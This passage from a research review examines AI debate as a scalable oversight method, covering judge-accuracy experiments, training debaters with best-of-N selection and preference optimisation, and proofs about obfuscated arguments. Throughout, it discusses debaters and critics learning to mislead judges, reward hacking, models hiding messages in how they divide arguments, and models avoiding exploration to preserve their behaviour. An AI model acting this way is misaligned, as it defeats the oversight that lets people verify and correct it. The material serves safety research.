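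The judge, however, contributed almost nothing. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607, which is close to letting the experts supervise themselves. The judge could not have relied on their stated confidence to spot mistakes either, because models that settled on a wrong answer usually reported high confidence.

The method therefore depends on the models being honest. The researchers assume that they generally are, and say that dishonest models would undermine debate just as much. But dishonesty seems more damaging to disagreement resolution, because debate rewards each model for exposing the other's errors. In disagreement resolution, two models that share a false answer, or an interest in defending one, have no reason to challenge it. A dishonest model that refuses to concede could also wear down an honest one that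 is willing to change its mind. The experiment tested neither case, but GPT-4o often abandoned correct answers even when no one was trying to deceive it.

### Comparing the studies

The studies used different baselines and measures, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable.

| Study | Judge | Task | Baseline | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Four models | Six tasks with nothing hidden | Judge alone | Mixed; small gains at best |
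| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Five models | Programs and grid puzzles | Open consultancy | +14 to +16 points of macro-F1 in three pairings, none in two |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people | Claims about COVID-19 | Their own first answers | +7 points |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 92 people | Claims about technology | Their own first answers | +16 points; +10 with two further groups |
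| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Six models with no assigned belief | The same claims | Their own first answers | From +6 to −25 points |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | Two models | Expert-level questions | Double consultancy | −8 points; +5 for disagreement resolution |

The gains for people came from factual questions, where debaters could still tell the judge something new. Someone who has never heard of Concorde can read the whole question about supersonic flight and still lack the fact that settles it. In that respect, these experiments resemble the ones with hidden stories, except that no software verified what the debaters said. The program and puzzle results are better evidence that debate can help with reasoning, because a critic can point the judge to a failure that the judge can confirm. But all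 the judges in that study were models, and none of the human studies used problems of that kind. It is therefore still unknown whether debate helps people follow difficult reasoning when they already have all the facts.

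## Training debaters to win

A developer who trains models through debate rewards them for persuading the judge, because the questions that matter most have no answer key. As the debaters improve, the judge's verdicts will become more reliable if greater skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest side. If it helps the dishonest side more, training will teach models to mislead, as RLHF did in experiments by Wen and colleagues.

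### Selecting the most persuasive draft

Of the ways to study this question, best-of-N selection needs the fewest resources. It makes a debater more persuasive without training it. The debater writes N drafts of a speech. A second model, called the preference model, rates each draft by how convincing it predicts the judge would find it, and only the highest-rated draft goes into the debate.

In Khan and colleagues' version, the preference model takes each draft alongside a placeholder speech for the other side and outputs one letter, A or B. The draft's rating is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the letter for the draft's side. The misleading draft about Gorb, for example, had a rating of −0.048, which corresponds to the 95% mentioned earlier. Another draft for the same answer had a rating of −0.00015, or 99.98%.

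Researchers can adjust persuasive pressure by changing N, the number of drafts. With GPT-4-Turbo, the gains leveled off after 16 drafts. The cause is uncertain because the researchers also made the writing more random when they raised N to 32, which may have lowered the quality of the drafts.

Selection worked best when the preference model and the judge were the same model. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to choose speeches for a GPT-4-Turbo judge, accuracy was lower and increased less clearly with the debaters' skill. Selection therefore partly favors speeches that appeal to one particular judge.

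### Elo ratings

To compare debaters, researchers use Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. If debaters 1 and 2 have ratings *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, the expected share of debates that debater 1 wins is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400))

Khan and colleagues rated debaters on a scale where only differences matter, and they set Claude 2.1 with a single draft at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141 and Claude 2.1 with four drafts had a rating of 79. That 62-point difference implies that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 59% of their debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of −60, which implies that GPT-4-Turbo would beat it about 76% of the time.

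The ratings come from debates in which each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Software then finds the ratings whose predicted win rates are closest to the observed ones. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could track persuasiveness even on questions that nobody can answer.

When the answers are known, each debater can also have one rating for defending correct answers, *E*<sup>C</sup>, and another for defending incorrect ones, *E*<sup>I</sup>. If a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so

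judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*E*<sup>C</sup> − *E*<sup>I</sup>)/400))

A 200-point rating advantage for the correct side gives an accuracy of 76%, the figure that Khan's team reported for its model judge. Training improves accuracy only if it increases that advantage. If it raised the debater's ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect sides by 100 points each, the debater would be much more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy would not change.

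### Better debaters and better consultants

Khan and colleagues tested whether the gap widens by running a tournament between 20 debaters. These were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two Claude models, with different numbers of drafts or with revisions after criticism. Each debater met four opponents on 291 questions. Each then debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions, so that the accuracy figures came from stories not used in the ratings.

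Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judge accuracy also rose with these ratings. The pattern held with GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 as judges, even though GPT-4-Turbo selected the drafts in every case. The gains from selection therefore did not come only from exploiting GPT-4-Turbo's weaknesses.

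However, the underlying model predicted a debater's rating better than the number of drafts did. GPT-4-Turbo probably both reads stories more accurately and argues better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and careful reading should especially help a debater defending the correct answer. A comparison across models cannot separate the effects of these two skills. Arnesen and colleagues also point out that the direction of the trend is unclear among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4.

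A smaller experiment with human judges partly supports the trend. Khan and colleagues asked people to judge debates and consultancies by two weaker models, rated 79 and −60, and collected 519 verdicts. People judged these debates less accurately than those in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters. But their accuracy was about the same for both weaker models, despite the 139-point gap in ratings. Ratings based on model judges are evidently a poor guide to what persuades people.

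Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As selection made consultants more persuasive, judge accuracy fell, because consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending correct ones. If honest consultants persuade the judge with probability *h* and dishonest ones with probability *d*, and half are honest, then

judge accuracy = 0.5 + (*h* − *d*)/2

Dishonest consultants had much more room to improve than honest ones, who were already persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that selection also gives a model more chances to find a deceptive approach. The decline results partly from the format, because a judge who agrees with every consultant is right only half the time.

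### Rewarding debaters through reinforcement learning

Selection can only find arguments that a model already produces occasionally. Training can make them more common and may lead the model to new ones. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reported an early attempt at this training. The debaters and the judge started as versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. Training used 1,586 *QuALITY* questions and testing used 500 others, and the judge could not see the stories.

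Earlier debaters at Anthropic had struggled to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had each side write a single speech without seeing the other's. One model wrote both speeches. The winner's reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the loser's was the negative of that. If the judge gave the winning answer a probability of 80%, the winner's reward would be ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4. At 99%, it would be about 4.6, so the model could still gain a lot by making an already convinced judge more certain.

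Training raised the debaters' ratings, and selecting among drafts raised them further. In one version, the judge also trained on the correct answers while the debaters were learning. The table compares its accuracy on the test questions with that of a "blind" judge that trained the same way but saw only the question and the two answers.

| Training step | Judge who reads the speeches | Blind judge |
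|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The rise of 4.6 points reflects the judge's own training, because each figure averages over debaters of different strengths. It therefore does not show that better debaters make a judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan compared accuracy with the debaters' ratings directly and found no strong effect of ratings on accuracy. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the two debaters were equally skilled, though training made the judge less vulnerable to a mismatch.

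Because the blind judge already scored 67%, the speeches also had less room to raise accuracy than in Khan's experiments, where models scored 48% without help. The wording of some answers may have revealed whether they were correct, or Claude 2 may have known some of the stories.

### How Arnesen's team trained its debaters

Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained, so any change in accuracy had to come from the debaters. They first trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. They then had the model debate itself and learn from the results.

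For each question, the researchers chose one side as the target. The model wrote two alternative openings for that side and, after each opening, two alternative second speeches. This produced four versions of the debate, and the reward for each was the judge's final confidence in the target's answer. An opening's reward was the average reward of the two versions that began with it.

Suppose the judge ends with 80% and 60% confidence in the two versions that begin with the first opening, and 55% and 45% in the two that begin with the second. Averaging these gives the openings scores of 0.7 and 0.5. Each set of four versions provides three pairs of speeches to compare, one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches. The team ran two rounds of data collection, each producing 7,512 pairs from both sides of 1,252 questions.

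The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely. The standard method records only which output was better, so it treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. Arnesen and colleagues instead converted the two rewards, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, into a strength of preference:

preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)))

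With γ set to 7 for debate, rewards of 0.70 and 0.50 give an 80% preference for the first opening. Rewards of 0.70 and 0.68 give only a 53% preference, so the model learns little from near ties.

Training then tries to make the model's own preferences match these numbers. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> be the changes in the log-probability of each speech since training began. Leaving aside a small extra term that favors the better speech, the match is exact when

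β(*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>) = γ(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)

The constant β, here 0.5, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. In the example, *c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub> would be 2.8, so training would make the first opening about 16 times more likely relative to the second than it was before.

The team also tried rewards based on the logarithm of the judge's confidence and on its log-odds, which is close to what Radhakrishnan used. Both beat standard preference optimization but lost to the plain confidence reward, winning 41% and 42% of their debates against it. The plain reward increases little when a debater moves a judge from 98% to 99%, which may be why it worked better.

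### What the training changed

Training debaters to win made judges about four points more accurate in debate, even though the debaters' reward never depended on the correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues found no clear relationship between consultants' skill and judges' accuracy, even in double consultancy, where average accuracy came within two points of debate's.

| | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
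| Win rate before and after training | 31% → 67% | 36% → about 50% |
| Change in words quoted from the story | +96% | −70% (barely significant) |
| Agreement between two judges about which versions were most persuasive (correlation) | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Change in judge accuracy | +4 points | No clear trend |

The debaters' and consultants' win rates are not comparable, because debaters competed against other versions of themselves, while consultants only had to persuade the judge. The other rows suggest why debate training helped. The debaters learned to offer more evidence, whereas 98% of the text the trained consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debaters' improvement also carried over almost perfectly to GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against. The consultants' improvement carried over much less, so they had probably learned some tricks that worked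 only on the judge they trained against.

Arnesen and colleagues argue that a trick such as repetition cannot make a judge more accurate if it works equally well for true and false answers. An opponent makes such tricks less effective, because an unsupported claim looks weak beside a well-supported one. Tricks could also become less effective without rebuttals, as long as the judge compares the speeches during training.

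The consultants had trained alone, however, so despite the flat trend, they might improve if the judge compared them during training. Radhakrishnan's debaters trained in roughly this way, competing without reading each other's speeches, but that study found no strong effect of their skill on accuracy.

The statistical evidence for the four-point gain is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. Arnesen and colleagues report *p* < 10<sup>−6</sup>, but four points on 433 questions is a net change of about 17 verdicts. Even if only 17 verdicts had changed, all in the right direction, a test on one verdict per question would give a *p*-value of about 10<sup>−5</sup>. The reported test must have used more data from the same questions, such as verdicts on several versions of the debater. The extra data make the result more reliable for these questions, but are less informative about how far it would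 hold for new ones.

### Rewarding correct answers

These experiments measured whether the judge reached the right verdict when one debater had to defend a wrong answer. A developer also wants to know whether the trained model gives better answers. Kenton and colleagues focus on that question in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their 2026 study of models trained on mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the ratings that people supply in RLHF. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

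Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate can keep the judge robust throughout training, whereas a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed reward model. However, they also describe another 2026 experiment that trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker model as judge. The answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms.

Those two results are compatible. For example, if a critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of wrong answers and, with false objections, 20% of correct ones, the model giving the answers is rewarded 80% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Training therefore still favors correct answers. But the critic is also being trained, and if its false objections came to work as well as its true ones, the incentive to answer correctly would disappear. Rising answer accuracy therefore doesn't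 guarantee that the judge is still reliable.

This also limits what we can conclude from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested verdicts as rewards without using them in training. The judges that benefited from debate approved fewer wrong answers. This is valuable in a reward because approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. However, nobody had rewarded the critics for winning, and the judges might have done worse against critics that had learned to win.

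### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between the models grows. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for how well it judged debates and how well it misled judges. The debates had three rounds, and the debaters followed prompts without special training.

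On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good overseer might cope with very persuasive debaters. The result is less favorable than Khan's, because stronger debaters made judges more accurate in Khan's study but made little difference here.

They also estimated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed. With a total gap of 400 points, large enough for people to prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time, the best number of steps gave these success rates:

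| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding a hidden liar | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate had the highest success rate, but the comparison favors debate because random play almost never wins the other games. A judge who picks a side at random in a debate succeeds half the time, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance.

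The estimate is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart, and each set had just 20 questions. The estimate suggests that debate may not help a very weak judge much, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

### Would the trend continue with stronger models?

The most serious doubt about the encouraging results is whether they would hold if debaters argued better for wrong answers. Khan's debaters had been through RLHF, which tends to favor honesty, and they sometimes conceded when defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models. A small improvement on the dishonest side could matter a great deal. If it cut the correct side's advantage from 200 Elo points to 100, accuracy would drop from 76% to 64%.

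Arnesen's results partly answer this concern. The model learned from people who had argued for wrong answers, and was then rewarded for doing so itself, yet accuracy rose. But the model was small, and a more capable one might find better ways to deceive.

The range of skill was also limited. Arnesen's trained debater beat its untrained version 82.5% of the time, a difference of about 270 Elo points. Raising accuracy from 75% to 79% requires the correct side to gain only about 40 points more than the incorrect side. These figures are not exactly comparable, because each of Arnesen's wins combined two debates with the sides swapped. Even so, training seems to have mostly made both sides more persuasive, with only a small extra gain for the correct side. A modest change in what the incorrect side learns could reverse that extra gain.

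All of these training runs used models as judges, so it is also unknown what debaters would learn from the verdicts of human judges. They might find weaknesses in people that no model judge shares. These debaters were also far from ideal, and whether honesty would win under ideal play is a separate, theoretical question.

Radhakrishnan proposed a harder test, in which researchers assume the models are already scheming against them and check whether debate still works. The researchers would start with debaters trained to deceive and keep rewarding them for winning, while tracking the ratings for correct and incorrect answers separately. If the rating for incorrect answers began to rise faster, the researchers would know that further training was making the judge less accurate.

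## Arguments too long for the judge to check

In the experiments described so far, the judge could read everything the debaters wrote. An answer from a far stronger model might rest on an argument of a million steps, which no judge could read. The original hope for debate was that the debaters would narrow their disagreement to one small claim, and the judge would need to check only that claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value for some input. The first model traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes the step where the program calls a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version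 differs from the documented one. A person can check this last claim without understanding the rest of the program.

### Halving the dispute

A long sum shows how quickly debaters can narrow a dispute. Alice adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time and announces a total of 500,600, but the correct total is 500,500. At step 700, she added 700 to 244,650 and wrote 245,450 instead of 245,350, so all her later running totals are 100 too high. Bob has added the numbers correctly, and the judge has time to check only one addition.

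In each exchange, Alice states her running total about halfway through the disputed steps. If Bob accepts it, the mistake must come later. If he rejects it, the mistake is at that step or earlier.

| Exchange | Steps in dispute | Alice's running total | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,000 | 125,250 after step 500 | Accepts |
| 2 | 501–1,000 | 281,725 after step 750 | Rejects |
| 3 | 501–750 | 195,625 after step 625 | Accepts |
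| 4 | 626–750 | 237,016 after step 688 | Accepts |
| 5 | 689–750 | 258,940 after step 719 | Rejects |
| 6 | 689–719 | 248,260 after step 704 | Rejects |
| 7 | 689–704 | 242,556 after step 696 | Accepts |
| 8 | 697–704 | 245,450 after step 700 | Rejects |
| 9 | 697–700 | 243,951 after step 698 | Accepts |
| 10 | 699–700 | 244,650 after step 699 | Accepts |

Only step 700 is left. The judge adds 700 to 244,650 and sees that Alice is wrong. If Alice had made no mistake and Bob had objected anyway, the exchanges would have ended at a correct step and she would have won. An argument of *T* steps takes about log₂ *T* exchanges, so a million steps would take about 20.

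Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result in their 2018 proposal. A judge with a reasonable amount of computing time could settle any question in a class called PSPACE by watching a debate. These are the questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. ("Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) One such question is who would win the board game Hex on an enormous board if both sides played perfectly. Working that out might take longer than the age of the universe, but two perfect players could settle it with a single game, and the judge would only have to see who won.

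The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, and that the judge is right about the last small claim. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) extended it to questions whose proofs may be exponentially long, again assuming unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real models would come close enough to perfect play by using compact representations of a problem, which the models could unpack for the judge one piece at a time. Their experiments convinced them that this was too optimistic.

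### When neither side can find the flaw

Suppose that Bob has not added the numbers. He remembers from a textbook that the total is 500,500, so he knows that Alice is wrong, but he cannot tell whether her running total after step 500 is correct. He has to guess which half contains the mistake, and then make nine more guesses like it. His chance of reaching step 700 is about 1 in 1,000. After one wrong guess, every remaining step is correct, so the judge finds nothing wrong and Alice wins, even if she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

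Barnes and Christiano found that people can build such arguments on purpose. They ran debates between people on physics questions, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. A debater defending a wrong answer could choose a related claim that was about 50% likely to be true, assume it was true, and use it to support the answer. If the debater does this with ten independent claims, the chance that at least one is false is more than 99.9%. A false assumption makes it easy to defend a false conclusion, and neither side knows which assumption is false. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem, and believed that a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

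RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has managed to factor, illustrates the problem. The honest debater argues that the number is composite because a reliable test shows that it is, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an honest debater who could tell which one at every stage could factor the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

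A judge might resolve this example by learning that proving a test correct is much easier than factoring. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Rejecting every long argument would not help, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest physics argument had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for the smallest claims was about 100% versus 96%. The judge often needed at least 99% confidence to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. If 30 independent claims each had a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 74%.

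Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checking would be likely to expose a flaw. This is possible if the argument is short compared with the computing power available, or if only a large number of errors could make it fail. They thought that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

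In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which removes the repeated narrowing. Alice writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob looks for a mistake in it. For the sum, Alice would list all 1,000 running totals, Bob would point to the mistake at step 700, and the judge would check that one addition.

If the debaters write out the whole argument, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, because no mistake can be hidden in an unstated step. The judge may need to answer only one question, but the debaters have to produce and check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this can be impractical. A model may reach an answer by a short route that only another model could follow, while the version a person could judge is far too long to write out.

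In the programming example, the first model would have to document every part of the program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method therefore works for limited debaters but covers fewer problems than the 2018 result suggested.

### Forecasting errors instead of locating them

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, returns to narrowing the debate to one smaller claim at a time but changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim.

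Suppose Alice's answer depends on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can forecast that exactly one is false, with all ten equally likely. He then gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but gives her answer no chance at all, because it needs all ten. If Alice chooses a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, her average gain once its truth comes out is

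0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. She would gain only if she knew something about the flaw's location that Bob had missed when he made his forecast.

An honest Alice can still win against a Bob who gives bad forecasts. She follows the claims on which he is furthest from the truth. Eventually he must either contradict an earlier forecast or face the human judgment. The rewards grow from round to round, so she gains more when his error comes out than she lost before.

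The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum average payoff if she can answer every claim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob also has a strategy that keeps her payoff close to the level warranted by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she has only unstable arguments, her payoff falls even when her answer is true, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

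These guarantees have several limits. They hold on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to reach a balance in which she commits to a strategy and he adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but their proof's limit on his computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so the theorem is useful only for arguments that split into a few claims at a time. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find him some other way. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly.

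### What makes an argument stable

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published studies of a drug support it, and says that 66 do and 33 do not. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 studies support the drug, so she must have misclassified at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of exposing an error by checking one of the 66 at random, even if he doesn't know which studies she misclassified.

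If Alice instead says that only 50 studies support the drug, one bad study is enough to overturn her conclusion, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means a more stable argument.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Lowest chance that one random check finds an error | ρ |
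|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug, and the majority decides | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug, and the majority decides | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 99 steps are correct, and the conclusion needs all of them | 1 | 1% | 99 |

The sum from 1 to 1,000 is unstable in this sense, since a single mistake ruins it. Each time Alice splits it in two, both halves have to be correct, so ρ is 2. After ten splits, the chance of reaching the mistake by random choice is only 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰). Mathematical proofs have the same problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could write the mathematical parts of an argument in a formal language that software can check, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

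### A guarantee for every question

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use random checking directly. Their protocol of October 2026 covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, and its rules are simpler:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says whether each is true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on how these answers combine, for example by majority vote.
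2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one smaller claim at random. The same calculation tells him how likely he should be to pick each one.
4. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it.

If Alice's main answer is wrong, enough of her smaller answers must also be wrong to change the conclusion. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong one. The same is true at each level, so after *d* levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

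With three levels and 99 claims at each split, the full argument would end in 970,299 small claims. With ρ equal to 4, one run of the protocol would catch a false answer at least 1 time in 64. Repeating it 191 times would catch a false answer at least 95% of the time, and a person would have to judge only 191 claims.

This guarantee holds for every individual question. Each debater also does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does, which should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate. Bob only has to work out how Alice's argument fits together, not which of her claims is false. But Alice still has to know the answers to the smaller claims and have a stable argument. Irving, commenting on prover-estimator debate, stresses that Alice must know these answers. Otherwise, one could recode a problem mathematically so that there always seemed to be plenty of independent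 evidence.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on such problems if it can use human judgment only by asking for more of it. In the example with ρ equal to 4, such a protocol needs at least 58 human judgments to be right 95% of the time. Li and colleagues doubt that the standard way around such limits would work, because it would require something like reading the code of the judge's mind, but they leave open whether some other assumption about the judge could help.

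A more practical difficulty is that judges make mistakes, while the proof treats the judge's answer as correct by definition. If judges were wrong about 1% of the final claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of her 191 runs about 85% of the time, so the developer could no longer treat one loss as proof that she was wrong. They would have to compare her loss rate with the judges' error rate, and a dishonest Alice might lose only slightly more often than an honest one.

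### How the experiments differ

In these theoretical protocols, the judge answers one small question and fixed rules determine the winner, but in most of the experiments, including those with *QuALITY* stories, the judge reads the whole transcript and decides which answer is right. The theorems therefore do not predict the results of those experiments, so the judges' accuracy does not test the theorems.

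The experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks that studies since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and he wants more experiments with people and new sets of questions designed to bring it out. The story questions seem particularly unlikely to bring it out, because honest debaters had the whole story and, though they often missed the best passage, could have found it by reading about 5,000 words.

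A judge who reads the whole transcript can notice when several true claims together create a false impression, but a judge who sees only one small claim can't. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they had people debate by selecting one claim at a time. They added a rule that let debaters dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. Debaters also made vague statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater from when the statement was made, so that the copy didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute. This rule was meant for models, which are easy to copy, so human debaters could only imitate it.

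Li and colleagues mention a method that may be the most similar one in large-scale use. Developers trained a model on mathematical proofs by having one model criticize a proof and another criticize the criticism. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build their own rules into language model training.

### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch one for a model trained through debate. Besides debate, they say the case needs exploration guarantees, good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Together, these would solve outer alignment, the problem of making sure training rewards the behavior developers want.

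Exploration guarantees are assurances that a model tries enough different behavior during training. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does, so if a critic never tries the winning objection, training cannot teach it that objection. A model that acts to preserve its current behavior might even avoid trying what developers hope to reward. None of the protocols above prevents this, because their theorems describe the best strategies but don't show that training will find them.

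Good human input matters because a debate can only lead the judge to a small claim. If people consistently make the same mistake about such claims, debate will train models to exploit it, and running the protocol more often does not help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem and say that the sketch has many more holes to fill. Irving is an author of both papers.

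Even a perfect reward would not settle what the model does after training. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that safety cases of this kind depend on further assumptions about training and deployment, and that a debater can be honest, follow all the rules and still reveal information in the transcript that it should not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the related worry that a debater could hide information in how it divides an argument into smaller claims. There are usually many valid ways to divide it, and the model could choose among them to send a message that the judge would not notice.

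### The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving discussed these prospects for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superhuman AI, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) shows that they began by looking for their largest disagreements. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of making superhuman systems safe, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors." Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, signaled strong disagreement.

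Yudkowsky's claim is about the people who would have to do the work, so a sound protocol would not refute it. Even the specialists published a main theorem with a mistake in it, and the requirements above also strongly support his claim. A developer would need stable arguments, models that know the answers to their own smaller claims, training that explores widely, reliable judges and a model that stays honest in use, all at once. If one failed, the developer might not find out, since debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check.

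The case for Irving's side is that researchers found and corrected that mistake, and that the problem has become much more tractable since 2020. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to obfuscated arguments. Six years later, two protocols handle them for stable problems, under conditions precise enough to test. The protocols reject unstable arguments, so the developer loses a useful answer, but a false one isn't rewarded. The safety case also lists what is missing, so that different groups can work on each part.

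The theory gives Irving some support on obfuscated arguments but proves nothing about institutions. How much support it gives depends on how many important questions have stable arguments that a model can produce. Barnes and Christiano expected many to lack such arguments, and the limit that Li and colleagues proved means that better debate rules alone would not let debate settle those questions. Nobody has yet measured how common such questions are.
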